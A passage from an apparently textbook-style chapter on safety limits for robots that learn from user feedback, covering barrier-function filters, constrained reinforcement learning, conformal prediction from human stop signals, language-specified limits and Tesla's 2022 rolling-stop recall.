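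They would also have to record how much people watch the robot, preferably by tracking where they look, since the Tesla drivers showed that someone can nudge the wheel without paying attention. By logging new rooms, tasks and visitors, they could tell whether the robot was working in conditions that its earlier tests didn't cover. They should keep people's answers about how safe they feel separate from the physical measurements, because people may feel safer even as the measurements get worse, or less safe as they improve.

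For comparison, some households should have a robot that does not learn. If people in both groups watch the robot less and tolerate closer passes over the months, they are getting used to robots in general. If tolerance grows only in the households where the robot learns, its adaptation is probably part of the cause.

Such a study would also have to last longer than a month. In the first four weeks of the example, Maria's distance shrinks from 1.3 metres to 1.06, which a researcher would reasonably record as a safe change.

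## Limits that learning cannot change

Maria's preferred distance could shrink for years without endangering her if the robot were unable to act on any value below half a metre. Many engineers therefore let a robot adapt freely, but only among actions that meet fixed safety requirements. If $A(x)$ is the set of actions that meet them in situation $x$, the robot chooses

$$a = \arg\max_{a' \in A(x)} R_{\text{user}}(x, a').$$

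Feedback may change $R_{\text{user}}$, the reward that represents what the user likes, but it does not change the set of actions $A(x)$. However much Maria's brother enjoys fast passes, his ratings cannot add an action to that set.

Engineers can enforce a safety limit while they train the policy, while the robot plans, or just before it moves. This choice affects how well the limit holds as the robot keeps learning.

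### A speed limit that tightens with distance

A *safety filter* is a component that checks each action the policy proposes and changes or blocks those that would break a limit. Suppose the kitchen robot must stay at least $D_{\min} = 0.5$ metres from people. A filter that stepped in only at half a metre would be too late, because the robot needs room to brake. Engineers solve this with a *control barrier function*, a quantity that is positive while the robot is within the limit and zero at its edge. The simplest one here is the spare distance,

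$$h = d - D_{\min},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the person. The filter lets $h$ shrink only in proportion to how much of it is left:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h.$$

If the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed $v$, then $h$ shrinks at the rate $v$, and the rule becomes

$$v \le k\,(d - D_{\min}).$$

Let $k$ be 1 per second, and suppose the policy has learned that the family likes brisk service and always proposes 0.8 metres per second:

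| Distance (metres) | Highest speed allowed (metres per second) | Robot's speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If a robot approaches a person as fast as the rule allows, then $t$ seconds after it comes within 1.3 metres, it is still $0.8\,e^{-t}$ metres outside the half-metre limit. It is 0.79 metres from the person after one second and 0.54 metres after three, and it never reaches half a metre. The filter enforces this limit whatever the policy proposes, even if bad feedback has ruined the policy.

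If Maria walks towards the robot at speed $u$, the rule becomes $v \le k(d - D_{\min}) - u$. When she is 0.9 metres away and walking at 1 metre per second, the robot has to back away at 0.6 metres per second. In a narrow kitchen it may not have room to do so, and then no filter can keep the minimum distance.

In this example, feedback can change the proposed speed but not $k$ or $D_{\min}$. An engineer could let the robot learn those too, and people might well praise the result, since a higher $k$ makes the robot quicker. The brakes described earlier need about 0.32 metres to stop the robot from 0.8 metres per second. With $k = 1$, the robot starts to slow down 0.8 metres before it reaches $D_{\min}$. With $k = 2.5$, it starts only 0.32 metres before, which leaves just enough room to stop. If feedback raised $k$ from 1 by 8% a week, it would pass 2.5 in the twelfth week. At $k = 4$, the robot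 would stay at full speed until it was 0.7 metres from the person, and even hard braking would stop it only 0.38 metres away.

Lowering $D_{\min}$ is harder to notice. If feedback reduced it to 0.3 metres, the robot could move at 0.6 metres per second when it was 0.9 metres from a person, and come within 0.3 metres of them without breaking its rule. The mathematical guarantee would still hold, but for a distance of 0.3 metres instead of the intended minimum.

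Feedback can do no such harm if it can only make the limits stricter. The filter could use

$$D = \max(0.5,\ D_{\text{user}}),$$

so that Maria's 1.3 metres counted and her brother's 20 centimetres did not. If Maria later relaxed, her distance could fall back to half a metre but no further.

### Filters for vision-language-action models

A barrier rule needs to know where things are, but a vision-language-action model doesn't report any distances. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter called AEGIS to bridge this gap. A separate vision-language model looks at the scene and the instruction and names the obstacle most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. Depth cameras locate it, and software encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids. The filter then finds the action $u$ that solves

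$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h,$$

where $u_{\text{policy}}$ is the proposed action and $h$ is now the gap between the ellipsoids. The robot therefore carries out the permitted action closest to the one its policy proposed, and harmless proposals pass unchanged. Hu and colleagues set $k$ to 10 per second. That would be reckless for the kitchen robot, but their model of the arm assumes that its speed follows commands instantly, so it leaves no room for braking.

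SafeLIBERO is a set of 1,600 simulated trials with everyday objects as obstacles. In these trials, Physical Intelligence's policy $\pi_{0.5}$ avoided all collisions 17.1% of the time on its own and 68.9% of the time with the AEGIS filter. The filter also raised the task success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot no longer knocked over things that then hid the object it was looking for. On the longest tasks, though, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

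Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids completely enclose the gripper and the correct obstacle. In practice, the system sometimes picked the wrong object, misjudged its position or trimmed too much from its outline, and almost a third of the filtered trials included a collision. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the robot's elbow could still hit something.

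*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AEGIS and similar filters identify obstacles only once, at the start of a task. The paper's own filter, KNOWS, updates the position of every object at each step. To avoid steering the robot away from the object it should pick up, KNOWS uses one of the policy's *attention heads*, small parts of the network that determine which areas of an image the network uses. This head reliably focuses on the object the robot is about to approach, and the filter treats everything else as an obstacle. If the filter finds no safe action, the robot stops.

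Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with no filter and with one that received an obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. These are averages over the benchmark's four groups of tasks:

| Filter | Trials with a collision, still obstacles | Trials with a collision, moving obstacles | Tasks completed, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% | 69% |
| Position fixed at the start | 21% | 71% | 64% |
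| KNOWS | 27% | 27% | 69% |

Once obstacles moved, a filter that used their old positions was hardly better than no filter. With KNOWS, the robot did much better but still collided in more than a quarter of trials, which would be unacceptable around people. Each obstacle moved in a straight line for a second and a half and then stopped, so it was far easier to follow than a toddler.

KNOWS has another weakness in a robot that learns, because Park and colleagues chose the attention head by examining a policy that they never retrained. If feedback changed the policy's weights, the head might stop following the target, and the filter could then mistake an obstacle for the thing to pick up. Any filter that uses part of the policy can change when that part changes, so engineers would have to test it again after every update.

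### Limits on average cost

Other researchers build the limit into training. *SafeDojo* (2026) gives one reason, which is that barrier filters need precise geometry and carefully calibrated cameras, and these are impractical in homes and other open settings. In *constrained learning*, the designer gives unsafe events a cost $c$, separate from the reward $r$, and training looks for the policy that solves

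$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le b.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many attempts, $\gamma$ discounts later events as before, and $b$ is the highest average cost the designer accepts. The computer usually maximizes the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. After each batch of attempts, it raises the penalty $\lambda$ if the average cost was above $b$ and lowers it if below.

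With constrained learning, the designer doesn't have to guess how many points a collision should lose. In the earlier example of fast passes, the robot would slow down only if a collision scored below −2,000, a number few people would have guessed. Constrained learning could find a large enough penalty, provided the training included enough collisions to measure their rate.

However, a limit on the average cost doesn't limit the cost of each action. Suppose the kitchen robot incurs a cost of 1 for every tenth of a second that it holds a knife within half a metre of someone, and that $b$ is 1 per evening, ignoring $\gamma$. A robot meets this limit if it holds a knife too close to someone for a tenth of a second every evening, but also if it incurs no cost for 99 evenings and then holds a knife beside a child for ten seconds on the next.

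Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied constrained learning to a vision-language-action model in simulated homes. They described hazards as logical conditions that are either true or false, such as hitting an obstacle that has just gone out of view, knocking a knife off the edge of a table or touching a hot stove. Each violation cost 1. For comparison, they used FLaRe, a method that trains the same kind of robot only to complete its tasks:

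| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Average cost, FLaRe | Average cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks combined, the safety cost fell by 84% and the success rate did not drop. The robot was also safer when it failed. On tasks that were almost impossible, its average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, which kept bumping into things.

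These are impressive reductions, but a robot that commits eight violations each time it fetches something is not safe. Zhang and colleagues set $b$ at 20% of the cost FLaRe had settled at. Researchers often set it this way to avoid choosing an arbitrary number, but a fifth of an unsafe robot's violations may still be far more than a family should accept. How safely the robot behaved also depended on what it had seen in training. Changing the colours in the scene raised the average cost of the third task to 15.3. When the researchers trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, its cost for finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9.

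*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) makes the designer's choice of limit easier to understand and question. It counts each violation as 1 and everything else as 0, so the limit $b$ becomes a permitted violation rate, such as 1%. For a robot that passes people 20 times a day, a 1% limit allows an average of one violation every five days.

Even a robot's average cost can exceed its limit in testing. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated cars with a cost limit of 25 per episode. Under ordinary constrained learning, 31.6% of test episodes in the hardest traffic had a cost above 100, which was enough to put the average above 31. When they added a reward bonus based on how safe a vision-language model rated each image, that share fell to 19.4%, but in the easiest traffic it rose from 14.0%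 to 32.7%. Some of the improvement may have come from cars that hardly drove. In the hardest traffic, 28.6% of episodes with the bonus had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

*SafeDojo* addresses a different problem, that a robot has to collide with things to learn from collisions. It trains the policy inside a model that predicts video of what would happen next, so the collisions are imaginary. In scenes like those it had trained on, the robot completed its task without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than with the best alternative. With obstacles in new places, it did only about as well as the best alternative that learned without such a model.

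Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace the average with a worst case. Let $\ell(x)$ be a safety margin that is negative when the robot breaks a limit. Leaving out a discount factor, the value of a situation is

$$V(x) = \max_\pi\ \min_t\ \ell(x_t),$$

the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. Suppose the kitchen robot is moving at 1 metre per second and is 0.7 metres from a child. Its present margin is 0.2 metres, but it needs half a metre to brake, so $V$ is −0.3. It is already too late, although the robot has not yet broken the limit.

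During training, a neural network estimates this value. Where the estimate is comfortably positive, the policy learns only to do its task, and elsewhere it learns only to become safer. On average over five simulated and real settings, the safety cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and the success rate rose by 13 percentage points. But the margins came from another model's answers to questions about each image, such as how close the nearest obstacle was, so the worst case is an estimate. Tayal and Nambi run the finished policy without a filter, so nothing checks the robot's actions if the estimate is wrong.

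All these training methods store the limit in the policy's weights, so further training on a family's ratings could erase it if that training omits the cost limit. New training has erased language models' refusals in a similar way. A separate filter would not change when the policy is retrained.

### Learning preferences among safe plans

Silver and colleagues keep the limit outside the part that learns. Their method, Coloring Between the Lines, treats each request to the feeding robot described earlier as a *constraint satisfaction problem*, a set of choices together with conditions that they must jointly meet. Engineers write the fixed conditions, and the robot adds conditions that it has learned about the user:

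$$\text{usable plans} = \{\,p : F(p) \text{ and } L_\theta(p)\,\}.$$

Here $F$ stands for the fixed conditions and $L_\theta$ for the learned ones. Feedback changes only $\theta$. Since a plan must meet both sets of conditions, learning can rule out more plans but cannot restore one that $F$ excludes. Suppose the robot can generate 200 plans for serving a meal, and 60 of them meet the fixed conditions. Maria's preferences might leave 9 of the 60 and her brother's might leave 25, but feedback from either of them cannot make the other 140 available.

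For a blocked view, the learned part, $\theta$, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the view the arm may cover. For sauces, it is a short text that a language model writes from the user's answers. The robot learns these conditions instead of memorizing a plan that worked, so it can find a new plan when someone moves the table. If no plan meets all the conditions, the robot falls back on a default behaviour, which engineers would also have to make safe.

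The web-based study mentioned earlier covered five imaginary meals. Participants didn't know which choices were personalised, but they significantly preferred them at every meal after the first. The comparison was reasonably demanding because the non-personalised version also used a language model and could identify odd pairings such as peanut butter and chips. But only one participant went on to use the real robot, and the study didn't test whether the fixed conditions kept people safe.

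Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the method's safety depends on how well engineers write those conditions. Engineers also have to decide which choices are matters of taste. For example, the feeding robot learns whether the user prefers to press a button for the next bite, open their mouth for it, or have it offered automatically. For someone who has trouble swallowing, automatic feeding could be a choking hazard, so waiting for a signal should be a safety requirement rather than a learned preference.

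### A driving style that crossed a legal limit

Tesla once made this kind of mistake in the settings of its cars. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a "rolling stop" feature in the company's Full Self-Driving (Beta) software. The feature let a car pass through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 kilometres per hour) without stopping first.

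Tesla's software let the car roll through a stop sign only if the function was enabled in the profile settings, the car detected no relevant traffic, cyclists or pedestrians nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla's engineers had written something like a safety filter, but it enforced their own view of when rolling was safe instead of the full stop that the sign requires. It could also account only for pedestrians the car had detected.

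Tesla introduced the function in October 2020. In January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, it recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. The recall document describes an increased risk of collision and doesn't mention traffic law, but Insurance Business' *Tesla under scrutiny as it slips out 'Mad Max' driving mode* reports that federal regulators said the function violated traffic law.

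This was customisation rather than learning, because the behaviour depended on a setting and on conditions that engineers had written in advance. A car that learned from its driver could come to do the same thing if the driver pressed the accelerator whenever it waited at an empty junction. That would be harder to discover, because there would be no setting for a regulator to ask about.

Removing one option also doesn't limit the options added later. In October 2025, Shepardson reported in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* that NHTSA was asking Tesla about a new, more aggressive driving style. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* mentions reports of cars in this mode speeding and rolling through stop signs. If the reports are accurate, Tesla had withdrawn one function without making a full stop compulsory in every later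 driving style.

### Where fixed limits fall short

Some hazards are hard to express as limits on distance or force. A robot can place a mug of hot tea gently on a table, a metre from anyone, and still leave it where a toddler can pull it down. Logical conditions like those of Zhang and colleagues can cover such cases, and people can also teach limits by labelling examples or describing a danger in words. But someone has to think of the hazard first, and the robot has to recognise it when it occurs.

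Even a simple distance limit depends on sensors. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that the robot and its surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes, so a target can be out of date before the robot acts on it. Suppose the kitchen robot may overestimate a distance by 0.1 metres and its data are 0.2 seconds old. If it moves at 0.8 metres per second towards someone walking towards it at 1 metre per second, the gap shrinks by 0.36 metres in that time. To be sure of keeping the robot half a metre away, the filter would have to use a minimum distance of 0.96 metres, though no margin would help if the robot failed to detect the person.

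A rule to stop at red lights is useless if the car doesn't detect that the light is red. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the US regulator NHTSA told Tesla that it had received 62 complaints that might relate to traffic violations, such as running red lights, by cars using Full Self-Driving. It was investigating, among other things, whether the software detected signals and signs accurately.

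Wide safety margins can make a robot less useful. A robot that must stay 0.96 metres away can't pass behind someone in a kitchen with 1.2 metres between the counters. Even the original half metre would prevent its gripper from handing anyone a cup. The designer needs a different limit for handovers, perhaps a very low speed and a small maximum force, and a reliable way for the robot to tell when a handover has begun. If the limits make the robot useless, the family may look for a way to switch them off. Safety and usefulness do not always conflict, though. In the tests of AEGIS, the filtered robot completed more tasks overall because it knocked over fewer things.

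A filter can also hide the fact that a policy is getting worse. At 0.9 metres, the barrier rule reduces proposed speeds of both 0.5 and 3 metres per second to 0.4. The family sees the same movement and gives it the same rating, so their feedback doesn't discourage the more dangerous proposal. In Park and colleagues' tests with still obstacles, the same policy collided in 82% of trials without a filter and 27% with KNOWS. Someone who had watched only the filtered robot would have greatly overrated the policy.

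The difference matters when the filter fails. Suppose the filter misses a person on one pass in 1,000, and the policy proposes a dangerous movement on one pass in 1,000. If these errors are independent, both occur together about once in a million passes. If a year of updates makes the policy propose dangerous movements on one pass in ten, both occur together about once in 10,000 passes. The risk is then a hundred times greater, although the robot may still have had no accidents.

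The filter can cause some of the bad proposals. Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training, such as unusually high ones, where the policy behaved erratically and could not resume its task.

Engineers can detect when a policy is getting worse by recording both the action it proposes, $u_{\text{policy}}$, and the action the robot takes, $u$. The size of each correction, $\lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert$, shows how much the robot is relying on its filter. Engineers could also penalize these corrections during training so that the policy learns to need fewer of them. A rise in corrections might only mean that the kitchen has become more crowded, so the repeated safety tests for drift should also run each version of the policy in simulation without its filter.

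## Safety limits taught by people

A filter can enforce only the limits that someone has given it. Engineers can write many limits in advance, such as the kitchen robot's half-metre limit, but some have to come from the people who live or work with the robot.

People teach robots safety limits partly because many hazards are hard to write down. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) give the example of a surgical robot in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, since nobody has a formula for how it may press on soft tissue. Other limits depend on facts that only the household knows. A home robot's mapping software registers an expensive rug as flat, empty floor, so the robot will drive over it with dirty wheels unless the owner objects.

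People also differ in what they tolerate, and their tolerance depends on several conditions at once. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) cites findings that people want more room when a robot passes them faster. The robot's posture matters too. In *CALM* (2026), a humanoid walks towards a seated person with its hands up to 45 centimetres in front of its torso, so a distance measured to the torso would overstate the gap by up to that much. Letting people show the robot what they object to is easier than writing a rule for every combination of speed, posture and person.

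### Stopping runs that look unsafe

Feldman and colleagues ask very little of the person who teaches the limit. The person watches the robot carry out a fixed policy, often in simulation so that failures do no damage, and stops any run that looks unsafe. The software stores the robot's state at the moment of each stop. If there are $N$ stored states, $x_1$ to $x_N$, the software later compares the robot's present state $x$ with the nearest of them:

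$$s(x) = \min_i\, d(x_i, x).$$

Here $d$ is any measure of how different two states are. The robot warns when $s(x)$ is at or below a threshold $r$. If $d$ is ordinary distance, the robot warns whenever its state is within $r$ of a stored state.

The researchers choose $r$ by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a threshold by ranking past examples. For each stored state, the software calculates the distance to its nearest neighbour among the other stored states. It sorts these $N$ distances and takes the $k$th smallest as the threshold, where

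$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the permitted miss rate, and the brackets mean that $k$ is rounded up.

Suppose Maria has stopped the kitchen robot 25 times and the permitted miss rate is 10%. Then $26 \times 0.9 = 23.4$, so the threshold is the 24th smallest of the 25 distances. The next unsafe state will be the 26th example. If it arises in the same way as the others, its distance is equally likely to take any of 26 ranks, so the chance that it falls within the threshold is at least 24 in 26, or 92%. (Strictly, the new state should also count as a possible neighbour of the old ones. That could only shrink the old distances, so leaving it out makes the robot warn more often, not less.)

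Twenty-five examples cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 26, or about 4%, because the formula would then require a 26th smallest distance, and there are only 25. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 unsafe examples. If only one run in a thousand looks unsafe, someone would have to watch about 99,000 runs to collect that many.

A second version of the method also uses the runs that Maria allowed to finish. The software subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest unsafe one. It sets the threshold in the same way, and the guarantee still holds. This version gave fewer false alarms in the researchers' tests.

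### Tests on quadcopters

Feldman and colleagues tested the method on quadcopter drones. In one simulation, the drone's controller had no information about four obstacles in the room, and 52% of its flights ended in a collision. The simulator labelled the collisions, so this experiment tested the statistics without a human judge. The researchers gave the method 25 unsafe examples, set the permitted miss rate at 20%, and ended each flight at the first warning. None of the 50 test flights collided.

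In another simulation, a neural network flew the drone through a gate using camera images. A researcher watched 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. The software compressed each image to 400 numbers before comparing it with the stored ones. Over 20 random divisions of the data, the average miss rate stayed below the permitted maximum.

To let the first drone act on warnings, the researchers had it look ahead along its planned path and steer towards a recorded safe flight if the path entered the warning region. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, collisions fell from 52% to 14% of flights. If missed warnings were the only cause of crashes, the expected collision rate would be about 5% (10% of 52%), so in this test either the system missed more dangerous flights than it does on average or its warnings came too late to help. Over 20 repetitions with new examples, the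 collision rate was close to 5%.

Finally, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights in a detailed copy of a real room and flagged 52 of them for problems such as flying through a ladder or too low over a table. The drone then made 30 real flights with the modified controller. It flew higher over the table and went around the ladder, though some flights briefly entered states that the system classified as suspect. The researchers ran the original controller only in simulation, so the real flights don't show how much the method reduced the risk.

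### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns runs that the person would have stopped:

$$P(\text{no warning} \mid \text{the run becomes unsafe}) \le \varepsilon.$$

The guarantee holds on average over many sets of examples, but a household has only one set. For a closely related method that keeps separate examples for setting the threshold, we know exactly how the miss rate varies from set to set. With 25 of these separate examples and a permitted miss rate of 10%, about 27% of sets would produce a threshold that misses more than 10% of unsafe runs.

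The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. A robot that warned all the time would never miss an unsafe run, but its family would soon ignore it. The warning may also come no earlier than the person would have pressed stop. If Maria tends to react late, the robot learns to warn late, so Feldman and colleagues suggest stopping runs early or storing the state from a few moments before.

The method copies the labeller's judgement, including any mistakes. If Maria never notices that the mugs are scalding, the robot can meet a 1% miss rate without ever warning about a scalding mug. With two labellers, the software can check whether the region learned from one labeller's examples covers the other's examples. If it doesn't, the labellers probably disagree about what is unsafe, and the robot can satisfy both by warning in either region.

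The condition that matters most for an adaptive robot is that future unsafe states must arise in the same way as the stored ones. Let $\Delta$ measure how much the mix of unsafe states has changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. The share of unsafe states that the robot flags is then at least

$$1-\varepsilon-\frac{N}{N+1}\,(2\Delta-\Delta^2).$$

The inequality in the published theorem is reversed, but the proof gives this lower bound. With 25 examples and a permitted miss rate of 10%, a change of 0.2 reduces the guaranteed share from 90% to 55%. In a simulation with a permitted miss rate of 5%, the system missed many more failures when the drone started from a side of the room missing from the examples. When a quarter of the examples came from that side, the miss rate stayed near 5%.

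### A guarantee for a policy that no longer exists

Learning changes the mix of unsafe states, because a robot that learns from being stopped will avoid the states where people stopped it, and its remaining failures will tend to occur elsewhere. Suppose Maria stops the kitchen robot 25 times as it carries a knife past her left side, and it learns to pass behind her instead. The stored states are all on her left, so the 10% miss rate does not apply to the passes behind her, where the robot could now hurt her.

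Feldman and colleagues saw this happen with the simulated drone. When they forbade the controller to enter the warning region, 32% of flights still collided, mostly at the corners of the obstacles. The warning region could not prevent these crashes because the controller was already avoiding all of it. The more successful version did not interfere with the original policy until a warning occurred, so the warnings still applied to the policy that was flying.

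Other systems have the same restriction. *SAFECAST* (2026), a failure detector for vision-language-action models, keeps the policy frozen while researchers train, calibrate and test the detector. Even then, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that such guarantees do not strictly hold once the robot is in use, because its surroundings, operators and hardware still change.

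One remedy is to collect new labels after every policy update, but this takes more runs when fewer of them look unsafe. Collecting 25 examples of runs that look unsafe takes about 50 runs if half look unsafe, but about 2,500 if 1% do, which is more than any family will watch after each update.

Some researchers instead add a margin for the update itself. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, start from a threshold $q$ measured under the current policy, which bounds the error in the robot's model of its own motion. The next policy must allow for an error of at least

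$$r_{\text{next}} \ge q + M,$$

where $M$ is the most by which the change of policy could increase that error. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses the same idea for robots that move among others. A small update needs a small $M$ and a large one may need a margin too wide to be useful. The calculation also requires a bound on how strongly a change in the policy affects the robot's path, and this bound grows exponentially with the length of the run. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits the update directly, by capping how much more likely the new policy can be to choose an action than a policy already known to be safe.

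### Rules that a crowd shares

One person's stops reflect one person's judgement. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, ask whether a robot can find the safety rules that many people share, even though they want different things. They write each person's reward as

$$r = r_{\text{user}} + r_{\text{share}},$$

where $r_{\text{user}}$ depends on the person's goals and $r_{\text{share}}$ is a large penalty for unsafe actions. If the penalty is large enough, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one, whatever else they like. For runs of 20 steps in which personal goals are worth at most 1 point a step, it has to exceed 40 points.

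A single reward model trained on everyone's choices would learn that people reject unsafe behaviour, but it would also learn the tastes of whoever supplied the most data. If most of the choices came from people who like slow robots, the robot would do worse at a new task that required speed. Lin and Brown therefore train a set of skills. Each skill suits some of the people, and it should be safe because they all reject unsafe behaviour. For a new task, the robot learns only which skill to use at each moment.

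They tested the new method in six simulated environments. Safety costs were scaled so that a robot trained only on the task reward had a cost of 1.00, and task scores so that a method that knew the true safety rule scored 1.00. Two versions of the new method reduced the average cost to 0.03 and 0.02, with task scores of 0.93 and 0.92. A simpler method, adding the crowd's reward to the task reward, gave a cost of 0.05 and a task score of 0.82. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the simpler method got clearly worse, while the new one hardly changed.

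However, a computer generated all the preferences from a reward that contained the safety rule, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a shared rule when one exists. Real people might not share one. Maria's brother would choose a faster pass even if it were slightly more dangerous, which breaks the assumption that safety outweighs every other wish. When Lin and Brown reversed some of the labels at random, safety got worse but task performance barely changed, so an engineer who tracked only task performance would not have noticed the drop in safety.

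### Risk learned from careful people

The crowd method needs examples of unsafe behaviour for people to reject. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, learn from safe behaviour alone. They filmed seven short videos of one person moving objects around others on a table, and recorded how much room the person left. They also had a language model rate about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe together) to 5 (safe). For two objects at a distance $d$, the method multiplies the two kinds of evidence:

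$$v(d) = P(\text{distance below } d \mid \text{safe}) \times P(\text{safe}).$$

The first factor comes from the videos and the second from the language model. Suppose a careful person holds a cup within 30 centimetres of a laptop 10% of the time, and within 60 centimetres 80% of the time. If the language model's rating corresponds to 0.2, then $v$ is 0.02 at 30 centimetres and 0.16 at 60. The robot keeps far enough away for $v$ to reach 0.1, so it would allow a distance of 60 centimetres but not 30.

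Fourteen people rated how risky a robot arm's movements were in 16 experiments, which gave 224 ratings for each method. The new method received the best possible rating 134 times, compared with 13 and 14 times for two policies trained on about 30 demonstrations. Movements that a person steered by remote control received it 62 times. These large differences are in how risky the movements looked to the raters. The researchers acknowledge that $v$ has no absolute physical meaning. Without unsafe examples, the method can rank situations by risk but can't estimate how often someone would get hurt.

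Originally, a rating of zero from the language model made $v$ zero at every distance. The researchers found this too conservative and made the effect of a zero rating fade as the objects move apart. With their settings, if the factor from the videos is close to 1, the robot may bring an object to within about 21 centimetres of something the language model rates as never safe to combine with it. That may be sensible for a cup and a laptop, but a designer would want a separate fixed limit for a knife and a child.

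### Limits stated in words

People can also tell the robot what to avoid. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024), a person gives an instruction such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model finds the area in the camera image, and the software marks it as forbidden on the floor plan. A safety filter then calculates the positions and headings from which the robot could no longer avoid the area, and takes over before the robot reaches one.

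In a simulated gym and hallway, and on a small real robot, this was the only tested method that avoided both ordinary obstacles and the areas people had described. The real robot took about 26 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 18 for a robot that drove through the taped area. The size of the forbidden area depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. When the person mentioned the "floormat and weights", the area was 0.83 times its true size, which left part of the hazard uncovered. It was 4.04 times the true size, and took up most of the room, when the person said "exercise station".

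In one test, the filter took 3 seconds to update, long enough for the simulated robot to travel 3 metres at its top speed of 1 metre per second. When the instruction came too late, the robot entered the area and then left as fast as it could. A robot given an urgent warning, such as "not near the baby!", needs to be able to stop before it has worked out what the words mean.

*From Words to Safety* (2025) translates free-form instructions into a set of predefined templates, which a filter can enforce. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, avoid templates in the filter itself. They train one neural network that takes an instruction such as "avoid the milk box" and estimates whether a proposed action will lead to a violation. If so, the filter looks for a similar action that it rates as safe. The researchers tested it on 50 simulated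 scenes for each task:

| Task and filter | Runs with a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block, no filter | 76% | 100% |
| Moving a block, exact object positions | 46% | 60% |
| Moving a block, camera images | 46% | 40% |
| Wiping a surface, no filter | 84% | 62% |
| Wiping a surface, exact object positions | 48% | 9% |
| Wiping a surface, camera images | 72% | 6% |

For wiping, success is the share of dirt removed. The filter did respond to the words. In a separate test of the block task, the arm hit the object it had been told to avoid in 26% of runs and touched an unmentioned one in 74%. With objects that were new to the filter, collisions rose from 26% to 52%. Even a filter given every object's exact position allowed collisions in almost half the runs, so poor vision can't fully explain the failures.

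Tabbara and colleagues also asked eleven vision-language models to judge from images whether the robot had violated a stated limit. The best one recognised only 56.4% of the violations, and two recognised none. The researchers therefore trained the filter on exact measurements from the simulator, which aren't available in a home. They state that the filter comes with no guarantees.

### Letting people tighten a limit but not loosen it

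If taught limits are this unreliable, a designer might adopt the rule that one user's feedback may tighten a safety limit but not loosen it, as in the earlier filter that used Maria's 1.3 metres but not her brother's 20 centimetres. If $A$ is the set of actions the robot may take and $B$ is the set that the new feedback accepts, the robot keeps only the actions in both:

$$A_{\text{new}} = A \cap B.$$

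Santos and colleagues' system works this way in effect, because each instruction adds a forbidden area and none removes one.

There is a good case for the rule. If the robot misunderstands feedback, a mistaken permission can injure someone, while a mistaken restriction usually just wastes time. One person's permission also doesn't cover others in the room, such as a visitor's toddler. The rule also stops small concessions from gradually making the robot less safe.

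Over time, though, the rule can leave a robot too restricted to be useful. Suppose that once a week someone stops the robot by mistake, and each mistake permanently removes 2% of its remaining movements. After a year, it would have only 35% of its original movements. Some restrictions also remain after the reason for them is gone, as when somebody mops up a spill that the robot was told to avoid. A designer can reduce the problem by letting restrictions expire or letting the person who added one withdraw it, as long as the engineers' original limit stays in place. The designer can also apply restrictions only where they are relevant. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) keeps a growing store of written rules and selects those that apply to each task, so a new rule about hot pans need not affect how the robot carries towels.

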